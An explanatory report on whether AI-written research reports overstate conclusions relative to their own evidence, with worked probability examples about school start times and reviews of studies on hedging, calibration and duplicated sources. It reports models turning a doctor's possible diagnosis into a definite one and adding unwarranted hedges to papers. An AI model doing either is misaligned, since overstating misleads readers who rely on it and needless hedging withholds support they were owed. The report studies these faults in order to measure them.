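# Do Model-Written Reports Conclude More Strongly Than Their Own Reasoning Supports?

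## What a model-written report contains, and how it expresses doubt

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write long analytical reports such as market studies, literature reviews and briefings. These reports present findings, most of them with some doubt, and then draw a conclusion. A conclusion that sounds more certain than the preceding text supports is an overstatement, even if every fact in it is correct.

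An invented example shows the pattern. A school board asks a model whether its secondary schools should start an hour later, and the body of the report contains three findings:

- In a 2019 trial at two Danish schools, later starts may have raised attendance slightly among pupils aged 15 to 17.
- A survey of 60 teachers suggests that pupils were more alert in the first lesson.
- One study found higher test scores, although the schools in it had volunteered and probably differed from the rest.

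The report ends: "Later start times improve attendance, alertness and results."

That sentence contains no invented facts, and the findings do point to improvements in attendance, alertness and test scores. But it omits the hedges "may have", "suggests" and "probably", along with any mention of the two schools, the 60 teachers and the volunteers. A conclusion supported by the findings would be closer to "Later starts may help a little, but the evidence comes from a few schools, some of them self-selected."

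### The layers of text

Model-written reports often come from a deep research system, a product that searches many sources and writes a long cited report. *RhinoInsight* (2025), which describes one such system, includes factual statements, executive summaries, insights and conclusions in the text of a report, along with citations that tie each claim to its evidence. The important distinction here is between the body, which gives the findings and the doubts about them, and the executive summary or conclusion, where the model condenses them.

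*AnalysisBank* (2026) describes a system that writes financial reports from companies' earnings calls. In the last stage, a single model call condenses the separate findings into a report. The prompt asks for an executive summary of three or four sentences that names the takeaway, the optimistic case and the key risk. It also asks for investment recommendations for the next day, week and month, each with the tag "long", "short" or "neutral" and a rationale of a sentence or two. This format leaves little room for doubts about individual findings. "Neutral" is the only tag that can express doubt, and it covers both "the price will probably stay put" and "nobody can tell".

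Benchmarks for these systems also shape what a good conclusion looks like. *Dr. Bench* (2025) awards two points if the conclusion summarizes the key findings and two more if the report avoids vague or repetitive statements. *DEER* (2025) has a stricter rule that the conclusion should synthesize the body without adding claims or evidence. The school report would arguably pass even that rule, because its conclusion cites no new study and raises no new topic. It does state an earlier claim more strongly, and a grader would have to decide whether that counts as a new claim.

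Human authors also state their findings more firmly in summaries than in discussions. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an open OpenAI model to score, from 1 to 10, how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the eight journals, the discussion scored lowest. All the journals belong to one publisher and no person checked the scores, but the result suggests that the human baseline for the gap between summary and discussion is not zero.

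Many current models write a reasoning trace before they write the report. According to OpenAI, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how the model uses the trace to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop paths that fail. The trace is ordinary text. The programmer Armin Ronacher explained in August 2026 that training gets the model to write into a scratchpad before its final answer, that special markers set the scratchpad off, and that software then routes it into a separate stream.

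Developers turn a pretrained language model into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of reasoning that scored well more likely. A smaller model can instead learn by distillation, imitating reasoning traces that a larger model wrote. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*.

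Users seldom see the raw trace. OpenAI withholds it and supplies a summary only when a developer asks for one. Anthropic never returns it. A different model writes the summary, which newer Claude models hide by default. Google offers summaries as a setting. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, however, returns the chain of thought itself with the answer. These rules cover what developers receive, and their applications may show users less. Hiding the trace goes back to OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* highlights two reasons from the company's explanation. OpenAI wanted the model to be free to reason about safety rules without exposing text that breaks them, and it wanted to prevent competitors from training on the traces.

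The user normally gets the body and the conclusion, and a busy user reads only the conclusion. With most closed models, outside researchers can at best compare the answer with a summary of the reasoning. Another model writes that summary and may change how certain the reasoning sounds.

### Hedges, boosters and limits of scope

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, and a booster is one that strengthens it. Thelwall gives "might" as an example of a hedge and "proven" as an example of a booster. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts both automatically, using short lists. Its hedges include "seem", "could", "perhaps", "likely" and "unclear", and its boosters include "clearly", "obviously", "definitely" and "undoubtedly". Because "not clearly" is not a booster, the counter skips a listed term if a word like "not" or "never" is among the three words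 before it.

Writers can also express doubt with verbs such as "suggest" and "appear", which do not commit them to the truth of what follows, and with phrases such as "according to", which attribute the claim to someone else (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From 'May' to 'Is'*). In a real case from the paper, a radiology report on a chest X-ray described extra space behind the breastbone and offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, as one possible explanation among others. A small open model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a condition that the radiologist had only raised as a possibility.

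Some evidence suggests that models hedge less than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models gave advice to quiz-takers, and the people used hedging terms about 40% more often. The advisers were trying to persuade, though, which a report is not supposed to do, and the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, are now old.

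Limits of scope state for whom, when and under what conditions a finding holds. They are harder to count because they contain no word of doubt. The Danish finding from the school report has several, and each deletion below makes the claim stronger. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Resulting sentence |
| --- | --- |
| None | In a 2019 trial at two Danish schools, later starts may have raised attendance slightly among pupils aged 15 to 17. |
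| Hedge deleted | In a 2019 trial at two Danish schools, later starts raised attendance slightly among pupils aged 15 to 17. |
| Population deleted | In a 2019 trial at two Danish schools, later starts raised attendance slightly. |
| Date, place and past tense deleted | Later starts raise attendance slightly. |
| Size of the effect deleted | Later starts raise attendance. |
| Booster added | Later starts clearly raise attendance. |
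| Description turned into advice | Schools should start later. |

Conditions work the same way: cut the clause about volunteers from the finding on test scores, and it seems to cover every school.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, identify three ways a summary can broaden a claim. It can drop the quantity or the group, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients; shift from the past tense to the present; or turn a description ("OCD patients benefit from CBT", a talking therapy) into a recommendation. Among the models they tested, dropping the quantity was the most common. They object to summaries that make broader claims than the original text, but not to all broad statements, since good evidence can justify one and readers want to know what a result means for them now.

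In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reworded a paper's claim about embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents text, while keeping the evidence fixed. Their system scores overstatement from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). A version that opened with "Our observations suggest" and called the effect "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1, and a plainer "We find" version scored 0.2. A version with "consistent" and "clarifies" scored 0.6, and one with "formally prove" scored 0.85. This example covers only one claim, and the last version changes more than tone, because the paper's evidence was experimental and it is false to say a proof exists if there is none. The lower-scoring versions are examples of the problem this report examines, since they differ in how strongly they state the claim but nobody would call any of them a lie.

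James and colleagues trained a model to produce those scores. More often, researchers use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted with instructions and perhaps some scored examples to rate or classify text in place of a human. An LLM judge is practical to run on thousands of sentences, but its ratings need to be checked against people's. Belem and colleagues checked one against ratings from 129 people, who judged which of two texts sounded more certain. The raters agreed only weakly with each other (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The LLM judge did about as well as a typical person, with ratings that correlated with the human consensus at 0.47, against 0.34 for the average individual rater.

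Writers can also hedge too much. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied qualifications that models added, with no basis in the material supplied, when revising single paragraphs from published papers. One paper had concluded that summaries from the journal eLife simplify more, and its readability scores confirmed this. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra replaced the conclusion with the statement that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". Two annotators who had the whole paper judged the change unnecessary. Both also considered some of the original claims overstated or contradicted, and they judged all 20 changes to those claims warranted. Because the same habit improved some paragraphs and damaged others, deciding whether a hedge is warranted requires checking the evidence, not just counting hedges.

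### Three questions about one conclusion

People who call a model "overconfident" may mean that it is often wrong when it sounds confident, that it sounds more confident than it is, or that its conclusion is stronger than its argument supports. These are separate faults that require separate tests.

Calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often its claims are true. For example, a model is well calibrated at 80% if about 80% of the claims it states with that confidence are true. Checking this requires many claims and their correct answers, so calibration can't be judged from a single report.

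Faithful calibration means that a model's wording matches its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is true. Researchers estimate that confidence from token probabilities, hidden states (the numbers inside the network) or agreement among repeated answers. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) give the example of a response that calls Barack Obama an American politician without hedging, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". To test that hedge, they would ask the model the question 20 more times. The hedge is unnecessary if nearly every answer gives 1961. If the years vary widely, the hedge is faithful, and stating 1961 without it would have been unfaithful even though the year is correct.

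Consistency with support compares a conclusion with the text meant to justify it. In the school report, the warranted confidence is the probability of the conclusion if the findings are accepted as written. The conclusion overstates if its wording conveys more confidence than that. Calculating this probability from several findings requires some care in combining probabilities. Thelwall similarly distinguishes epistemic certainty, the extent to which evidence supports a claim, from linguistic certainty, the strength with which an author states it. But evidence in his sense can change after publication as new studies appear, while the support inside a finished report is fixed.

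A report's reasoning can support its conclusion and the conclusion can still be wrong. Suppose a report on a heart drug describes four large trials, all with the same clear benefit, and concludes that the drug works. The trials as described support that conclusion, but the drug may be useless if the model misread them or the researchers faked the data.

If a national trial next year found better attendance, alertness and results everywhere, the school report's unhedged conclusion would prove true, and an accuracy check would count it as a success. It would still be an overstatement, because three weak findings gave the school board no good reason to be that sure. Equally weak findings on another subject would often lead to a false conclusion.

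Calibration also does not guarantee faithfulness. A model that attached 70% confidence to every answer, and was right 70% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, even if it gave the same answer to one question every time and answered another at random.

The hardest case is a conclusion that accurately reflects the model's internal confidence but is stronger than the report's evidence supports. A model may have been trained on hundreds of articles about school hours, and may give the same firm answer in 20 samples out of 20, while its report cites only three findings that don't support so firm a conclusion. The firm answer may be more useful if the model has more evidence than it cites, but a school board that wants to check the conclusion can't inspect what the model learned in training and has only the three findings to go on.

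Belem and colleagues found a sign that internal confidence and fit to the source are separate in practice as well. They asked models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and compared the answers with how the claim's certainty changed when the models rewrote it. The two were almost unrelated (a correlation of about −0.1), so the models were not simply making claims they agreed with sound more certain.

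Evidence on overstatement comes from several kinds of comparison, some closer to the school board's problem than others. Researchers compare summaries with their source texts, which determine how strong a claim should be. They also compare final answers with the reasoning traces that precede them, and the wording of an answer with the model's internal confidence. In audits of long reports, they check claims against the cited documents. When a model works as an agent, running code or experiments on its own, researchers can compare its final account with the log of what it did.

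## When a conclusion is stronger than its support

A hedged report can sometimes justify a firm conclusion, because four findings that each make a claim somewhat more likely can together make it almost certain. But a conclusion that depends on all four of a report's steps can be less than 50% likely even if each step is probably right. So the school board can't judge the last line of its report by how cautious the earlier sentences sound. It needs to know the warranted confidence, which is the conclusion's probability given the body of the report and depends on how the findings combine.

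### Steps that must all hold

Suppose a second report is about whether the schools will start later next year. This requires the council to fund the change, the bus company to redraw its routes, the teachers' union to accept the new hours, and the sports clubs to give up their afternoon slots. The body of the report describes each step as probable, at 80%. If the steps are independent, the probability that all four happen is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The conclusion "The schools will probably start later next year" is therefore too strong, even though each step is probable.

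A long argument needs very strong steps to support a confident conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to deploy. That part had seven components, and each needed about 99.3% confidence for the conclusion to reach 95%. With lower figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, confidence in the conclusion fell to 20%.

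Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the steps are independent, which real premises often aren't. A popular mayor might win over the council, the union and the clubs together. If the four steps either all succeed or all fail, the plan's probability is 0.8. If no two failures coincide, it is 1 − (4 × 0.2) = 0.2. Barrett and colleagues call this lower bound the "sum of doubts" and list independence among its assumptions, but the bound doesn't require independence. Without knowing how the steps are linked, a reader can only place the plan's probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but that is enough to reject "The schools will start later next year."

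Barrett and colleagues also point out that a more thorough report can seem weaker, since every extra uncertain step lowers the product. But a report that skips steps is no safer, because it relies on the same premises and leaves some of them out of the calculation.

Human analysts make this mistake too. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) criticized a "layering" effect in the main estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the conclusions reproduced by OnTheIssues, analysts in a few significant instances based new assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty in those judgments.

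### Separate evidence for one claim

Several findings can each add to the probability of the same claim, and a likelihood ratio measures how much one finding adds. Suppose a small trial has a 60% chance of finding a rise in attendance if later starts improve it, and a 20% chance of finding one by luck if they have no effect. A rise is then three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A finding with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's mind. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

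Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the updated odds. Even odds, 1 to 1, mean a probability of 0.5. One finding with a ratio of 3 makes the odds 3 to 1, which is 3 chances in 4, or 0.75. A second independent finding with the same ratio makes them 9 to 1, a third 27 to 1, and a fourth 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988.

These four findings together support "almost certainly", even though each alone supports only "probably". A model that concluded "later starts may improve attendance" would therefore understate the evidence.

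The result also depends on the starting odds. On the same evidence, a claim that began at odds of 1 to 99 would reach only 81 to 99, a probability of 0.45. Reports seldom give starting odds, so the warranted confidence is often a range. A conclusion is clearly overstated when it is too strong for every reasonable value in that range.

The findings also have to be independent, meaning that if someone already knew whether the claim was true, learning one result would not help them predict the others. Four trials that all recruited volunteer schools would not be independent in this sense, because the same bias could have produced all four results.

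### Evidence that repeats one source

Now suppose the four findings come from a newspaper article, a blog post, a policy brief and a ministry web page that all describe the same Danish trial. The trial multiplies the odds by 3. The other three documents add nothing, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the warranted confidence is 0.75. A model that counted them as four findings would calculate 0.988.

Many real cases fall in between, such as two papers on different outcomes of one trial. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much weight to give three agreeing reports from one source when each report alone is right 65% of the time. The last column of the table converts these weights into probabilities, starting from even odds.

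| Correlation between the reports' correctness | Worth in independent reports | Resulting probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

For measurements with normally distributed errors, *k* reports with correlation ρ are equivalent to *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, four findings are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. With a likelihood ratio of 3 each, that gives odds of roughly 10 to 1, or a probability of 0.91. The formula slightly overstates the equivalent number for yes-or-no reports. For three of them it gives 1.88, while the exact figure is 1.70.

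Shao and colleagues also gave models nearly 3,000 puzzles of this kind and told them how the reports depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three exact copies as 2.9 reports. Telling the models to count each source once made Opus and Sol do worse when the reports' errors were independent, because it meant ignoring good evidence. Opus and Sol can evidently do the arithmetic when given the dependencies between reports, but search results don't come with that information.

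With real documents, a model may correctly identify that two papers share a source and still treat them as independent evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) started from the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They gave GPT-5.5 a later analysis of STRIVE and a report on a separate trial, and asked which was independent of the main report. It picked the separate trial in all ten attempts. But when a different prompt asked it to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same thing happened in two other medical cases. In two further cases, an instruction to group papers by study cut the error from four attempts in five to none. Treating shared evidence as independent is the same mistake that turns 0.75 into 0.988, though these are only a handful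 of cases.

The problem occurs on a larger scale in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English articles had a near-copy at another outlet. In its tests with false claims about invented people, the small open model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Telling phi4 that the reprints came from one wire story lowered this only to 82%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the same note. All the models tested are now old.

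Deep research systems can also produce dependent evidence themselves when they split a question among several agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same underlying model or document collection may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages appear to. Similarly, according to UPI (2005), an official commission found that constant repetition in the US president's daily intelligence briefings on Iraq gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources.

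### The size and direction of the gap

Overstatement is a conclusion's decisiveness minus its warranted confidence. Decisiveness is how confident the conclusion sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. If "The schools will start later next year" scores 0.95 for decisiveness and the steps behind it warrant 0.41, the overstatement is +0.54. If "Later starts may improve attendance" scores 0.5 after four independent findings that warrant 0.988, the result is −0.49, an understatement.

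The minus sign is worth keeping because excessive caution can also harm readers. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a hedge changes what a hearer has good reason to believe, so a speaker who hedges for strategic reasons deprives the hearer of grounds for a firmer belief. A school board that reads "may" when the evidence is overwhelming could put off a change that would help its pupils.

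The sign also affects averages. A model that overstates by 0.3 in half its reports and understates by 0.3 in the other half has an average gap of zero, though every report is wrong by 0.3. Ignoring the sign gives an average of 0.3 but doesn't show whether the model tends to overstate or understate, so a fair test gives both figures.

The next table shows why the conclusion should be compared with warranted confidence rather than with the average hedging of the body, even though the average is easier to use. In each row, the body contains four statements that each convey a probability of 0.75, and the conclusion has a decisiveness of 0.9.

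| Relation between the four statements | Warranted confidence | Gap from warranted confidence | Gap from the body's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps that must all hold, independent | 0.32 | +0.58 | +0.15 |
| Independent evidence for one claim | 0.99 | −0.09 | +0.15 |
| Four repeats of one source | 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Comparing averages gives the same result for a serious overstatement, a moderate overstatement and a slight understatement. It would also give a better score to a model that padded the body with confident background facts, which raise the average but don't support the conclusion.

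Even the word "might" doesn't always express doubt about the answer. In van Elswyk's example from *Hedging in discourse*, "The monstera might have wilted" is a hedged answer to "Which plant wilted?" but a direct answer to "Might the monstera have wilted?" Likewise, in a report on whether a drug could damage the liver, "it could" may be the finding, and a count of hedging words would wrongly include it.

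### Doubts that the body settles, and doubts it abandons

A report's body can also contain hedges that no longer apply by the conclusion. The school report raised the concern that the schools with higher test scores had volunteered. Suppose there is a 30% chance that volunteering explains the scores, and that the claim that later starts raise scores has a probability of 0.5 if it does and 0.9 if it doesn't. Before anyone checks, the claim's probability is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.78.

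If the report later shows that the volunteers had the same scores as other schools before the change, and that this rules out the worry, the figure rises to 0.9. The conclusion can then omit the doubt, even if the body discussed it at length. If the report instead shows that something else about the volunteers explains their scores, the figure falls to 0.5. If the report never returns to the question, the figure stays at 0.78, and a conclusion written as though the worry had been ruled out overstates by 0.12. All three versions could contain the same hedge in the same paragraph, so a measure has to track whether and how the report resolves the doubt.

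Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater and treat it more strictly. In the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, a claim and every claim that rests on it count as unsupported until someone has refuted the doubt or explicitly accepted the remaining risk. This rule suits a decision about deploying a dangerous system. A market study would hardly ever reach a conclusion under it, so lowering the probability makes more sense there.

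Engineers disagree about how much resolving a doubt should increase confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of doubts resolved out of the number raised, such as three out of five. Confidence rises with each resolved doubt, but the method doesn't define by how much. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) says the severity of the doubts should count as well as their number. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a doubt should only restore the original confidence or raise it further.

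The school example suggests either can be right. An author who allowed for the volunteers from the start would have been at 0.78, and the check would raise that to 0.9. An author who overlooked them at first would have started at 0.9, dropped to 0.78 on noticing the problem, and returned to 0.9 after the check.

Comparing a report's conclusion with its body won't reveal unsupported claims in the body itself. Warranted confidence is judged by accepting what the body states, so a sentence such as "the volunteers are unlikely to have affected the result" counts as resolving the doubt even when no reason is given.

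### Conclusions that cover more than the evidence

A conclusion can keep every hedge from the body of a report and still overstate, if it applies them to a broader claim. Suppose the claim in the body is that later starts probably raised attendance at two Danish schools, and the claim in the conclusion is that later starts probably raise attendance in secondary schools. Let "probably" mean 0.8 in both places. If the Danish effect was real, suppose there is a 50% chance that it would also occur in most secondary schools, and if it wasn't, a 10% chance. The broader claim then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.42, so the overstatement is 0.8 − 0.42, or +0.38.

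Other definitions also treat scope and certainty as parts of one fault. Liao and colleagues instruct their LLM judge to call a claim overstated when the results support only a weaker or narrower version. Their examples include writing "consistently" when results vary and claiming a cause when the results show only an association. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a conclusion "smoothed" when it draws on several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) also includes claims of exclusivity, as when "a useful treatment" becomes "the only useful treatment".

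In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish five ways a claim can go beyond the passage it cites: in the relation it asserts, its certainty, its scope, its date or its numerical precision. In one of their cases, an answer cited a trial in children with prolonged seizures to support a claim about patients in general. In another, the cited passage gave the number of people each Ebola patient infects as around 1.5 to 2.0, but the answer gave it as 2.0.

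Wang and colleagues also note that some claims can't be ranked by strength. "Later starts may help every school" is less certain than "Later starts helped two schools" but covers far more, so comparing the wording doesn't settle which is stronger. A judge can instead use warranted confidence, asking how probable each claim is given the evidence and then whether its wording suggests a higher probability.

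### Firm advice from uncertain beliefs

The claim "Later starts improve attendance" and the recommendation "The board should try later starts" need different support. Suppose the board could run a one-term trial and go back if it failed. If later starts work, the trial brings 5 units of benefit. If they don't, it does 1 unit of harm. The trial is worth running when the probability of success times 5 exceeds the probability of failure times 1, so the probability of success must be above 1 in 6. If it is 0.4, the report can firmly recommend the trial, but "Later starts improve attendance" would still overstate the evidence.

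Medical guideline panels regularly face this problem. GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence, sometimes lets them make strong recommendations on weak evidence. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes these as situations in which a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. One example in *GRADE guidelines 15* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) is giving plasma or vitamin K to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull and can't wait for better trials.

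The exception is easy to abuse. Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic warn in *Can we trust strong recommendations based on low quality evidence?* that strong advice based on weak evidence often leads to harm. A recommendation needs its own support, which means explaining what happens if it is wrong and what drawbacks the alternatives have. A report should therefore be only as firm in saying "The board should start school later" as the probability that this is the best choice allows. That probability could be low even if later starts certainly raise attendance, because they might also leave younger children without a bus. If the body of the report never mentions drawbacks, it gives the board little basis for firm advice for or against the change.

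### The case for leaving the caveats out

One could defend the original school report by saying that a conclusion has to be short and that readers who saw the caveats in the body will apply them to the conclusion.

A conclusion doesn't have to repeat each caveat, but it should reflect their combined effect. A word such as "probably" and a phrase about scope are often enough. The school report's conclusion could leave out the 60 teachers and the ages of the Danish pupils to save space, but that doesn't justify a stronger claim. "Later starts may help a little" is shorter than the sentence that ended the report.

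Van Elswyk argues that a statement without a hedge signals, by default, that the speaker knows it to be true, and that a hedge cancels this signal. This would explain why "I don't know, but the monstera wilted" sounds contradictory, while "I don't know, but I think the monstera wilted" sounds fine. On this view, deleting "probably" from a conclusion adds a claim to know that it is true.

The philosophers Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) set a lower standard in *Assertion Is Weak*. They argue that asserting something takes no more than believing it, and that belief requires only fairly low confidence. If they are right, "Later starts improve attendance" might be an acceptable way to report a probability of 0.75. Their view weakens the case against some flat conclusions, but the board still can't tell from the sentence whether the probability is 0.75 or 0.99, and that difference could decide whether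 the board pays for new bus routes.

A later section covers experiments on whether readers carry the caveats over. But even a reader who remembers every caveat still has to combine them. In the report on next year's start times, the reader would have to notice that the plan needs all four steps, judge whether the council's vote affects the union's, and multiply the probabilities. Few people would get from four uses of "probably" to 0.41 in their heads.

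## Scoring the strength of a claim and matching it to its support

To measure overstatement in a report, an analyst extracts its claims, scores how decisive each conclusion sounds, finds the passages in the body that support it, and estimates how probable those passages make it. Subtracting that probability from the decisiveness score gives the overstatement for one conclusion, and averaging these differences gives a score for a report or a model. Most of the available tools were designed to check facts or to compare a model's wording with its internal confidence, so several need changes to measure overstatement.

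### Extracting claims

An atomic claim is a single checkable statement. "Later starts improve attendance and alertness" contains two, and the body of the report may support one much better than the other. A language model usually splits compound statements into atomic claims, and a second program can check the result. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a checker that looks for claims that are still compound, confirms that no dates, numbers or names were lost, and removes near-duplicates.

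A check that passes a date or name if it appears in at least one of the extracted claims is too lenient for measuring overstatement. Suppose a model splits "In a 2019 trial in Denmark, later starts raised attendance and improved alertness" into "In a 2019 trial in Denmark, later starts raised attendance" and "Later starts improved alertness". The check succeeds because the first claim keeps the year and country, but the second now seems to cover every school. *TriQua* (2026) stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches qualifiers such as the date and place to that fact, which can prevent this error. Its prompt also forbids stripping tense and other grammatical markers, which should keep "may have raised" from becoming "raised".

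Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give an example of a claim that follows from its source but still misleads. In the source, a guest named John Smith supports government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. An extractor might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker could then find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true. They test for this by adding as much context as possible to the claim, checking both versions against evidence, and counting the missing context as an error only if the verdict changes. An analyst can check for overstatement in a similar way, by restoring the missing context and seeing whether the warranted confidence changes.

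Metropolitansky and Larson also point out that splitting sentences into claims has no natural stopping point. "California implemented a plastic bag ban" can yield "California exists". Claims like that are certain and fully supported, so a thorough extractor would lower a report's average overstatement by adding trivia. Their extractor, Claimify, discards sentences without verifiable content. It could discard "The board should start school later", so an analyst who wants to score recommendations needs a separate rule for them.

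### Turning words into probabilities

Measuring the gap between decisiveness and warranted confidence requires putting both on the same scale. Yona and colleagues make this possible by defining decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to a claim being true, judging only from the response. "Later starts probably help" has a decisiveness of 0.7 if readers take it to mean a 70% chance.

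Intelligence analysts faced the same problem in 1951, when a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office that wrote it, had meant a chance of about 65%, but he found that his colleagues' readings ranged from 20% to 80%. In 1964 he proposed fixed probability ranges for such phrases. The US intelligence standard ICD 203 now sets its own ranges, as does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

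These scales prescribe what writers should mean. Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider instead surveyed people about what probability they attached to each phrase, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) reports the results. The last column of the table gives the range containing the middle half of the answers.

| Phrase | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC | Survey |
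| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | no such phrase | 90–98% |
| Very or highly likely | no such phrase | 80–95% | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% | 65–75% for "likely" |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% for "probably not" | 20–45% | 0–33% | 10–30% |

The IPCC's range for "likely" extends up to certainty, so a finding with a probability of 95% is "likely" on its scale but not on the ICD 203 scale. A judge that reads "likely" as 0.70 may therefore understate the evidence when a report quotes the IPCC.

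Readers agree on the meaning of some phrases much more than others. At least half of those surveyed gave exactly 50% for "about even", while the middle half of answers ranged from 65% to 85% for "we believe" and from 5% to 22% for "improbable". If the evidence warrants 75%, a conclusion that begins "we believe" matches it for the median reader, but overstates it by 10 percentage points for a reader at the top of that range and understates it by 10 for one at the bottom. A single decisiveness score hides this disagreement. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes both the mean and the spread of human ratings for each phrase in a judge prompt, but the judge must still return only one number.

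A probability can also be more or less well founded. The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among sources, and ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, found that models handle likelihood better. They gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and asked them to choose phrases for how likely the event was and how certain the prediction was. On a score from 0 to 1 for whether stronger phrases went with higher values, GPT-5.4 got 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty. (A different mathematical definition of certainty raised the 0.37 to 0.57.)

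### Word lists, classifiers and judges

The simplest way to score decisiveness is to count hedges and boosters from a list. Anyone can check the result, but the count can't be read as a probability, and it misses phrases that aren't on the list, such as "the picture is mixed". Counting also doesn't show what a hedge applies to. In "Later starts improve attendance, although the reason may be better sleep", the "may" applies only to the reason, so the claim about attendance is unhedged.

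In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used sentences that people had rated to train a small language model as a classifier. It predicts how much confidence, from 0 to 100, people would read into an answer. Its predictions were typically off by about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt and about 17 for GPT-5 with the prompt from Yona and colleagues. The classifier also took around a second to score answers that the GPT models took about ten minutes to score.

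The comparison favored the classifier, though, because it had trained on other ratings from the same pool of annotators, while GPT-5 had seen none. The scoring rules also differed, since the annotators had to give a refusal 0, while the prompt from Yona and colleagues gives it the maximum. Only 64 of the 1,622 test expressions came from the "high confidence" group, so the test provides little evidence about firm statements, which matter most for overstatement.

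An LLM judge needs only a prompt, not training data. Gani and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how assertive a statement is on a scale from 0 to 1. Their prompt describes both ends of the scale, includes an instruction to pay special attention to hedges, and ranks several hedges. It then gives scored examples, including a sentence with "probably" (0.689), one with "about even" (0.506), and "The answer is 100." (1.0).

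On 300 short factual answers, each containing a hedge from the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey, the judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.884 with the survey ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. On 759 longer texts that people had rated for assertiveness, the correlation was only 0.629, so the judge's scores account for about 40% of the variation in the human ratings. The typical error on these texts was about 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale.

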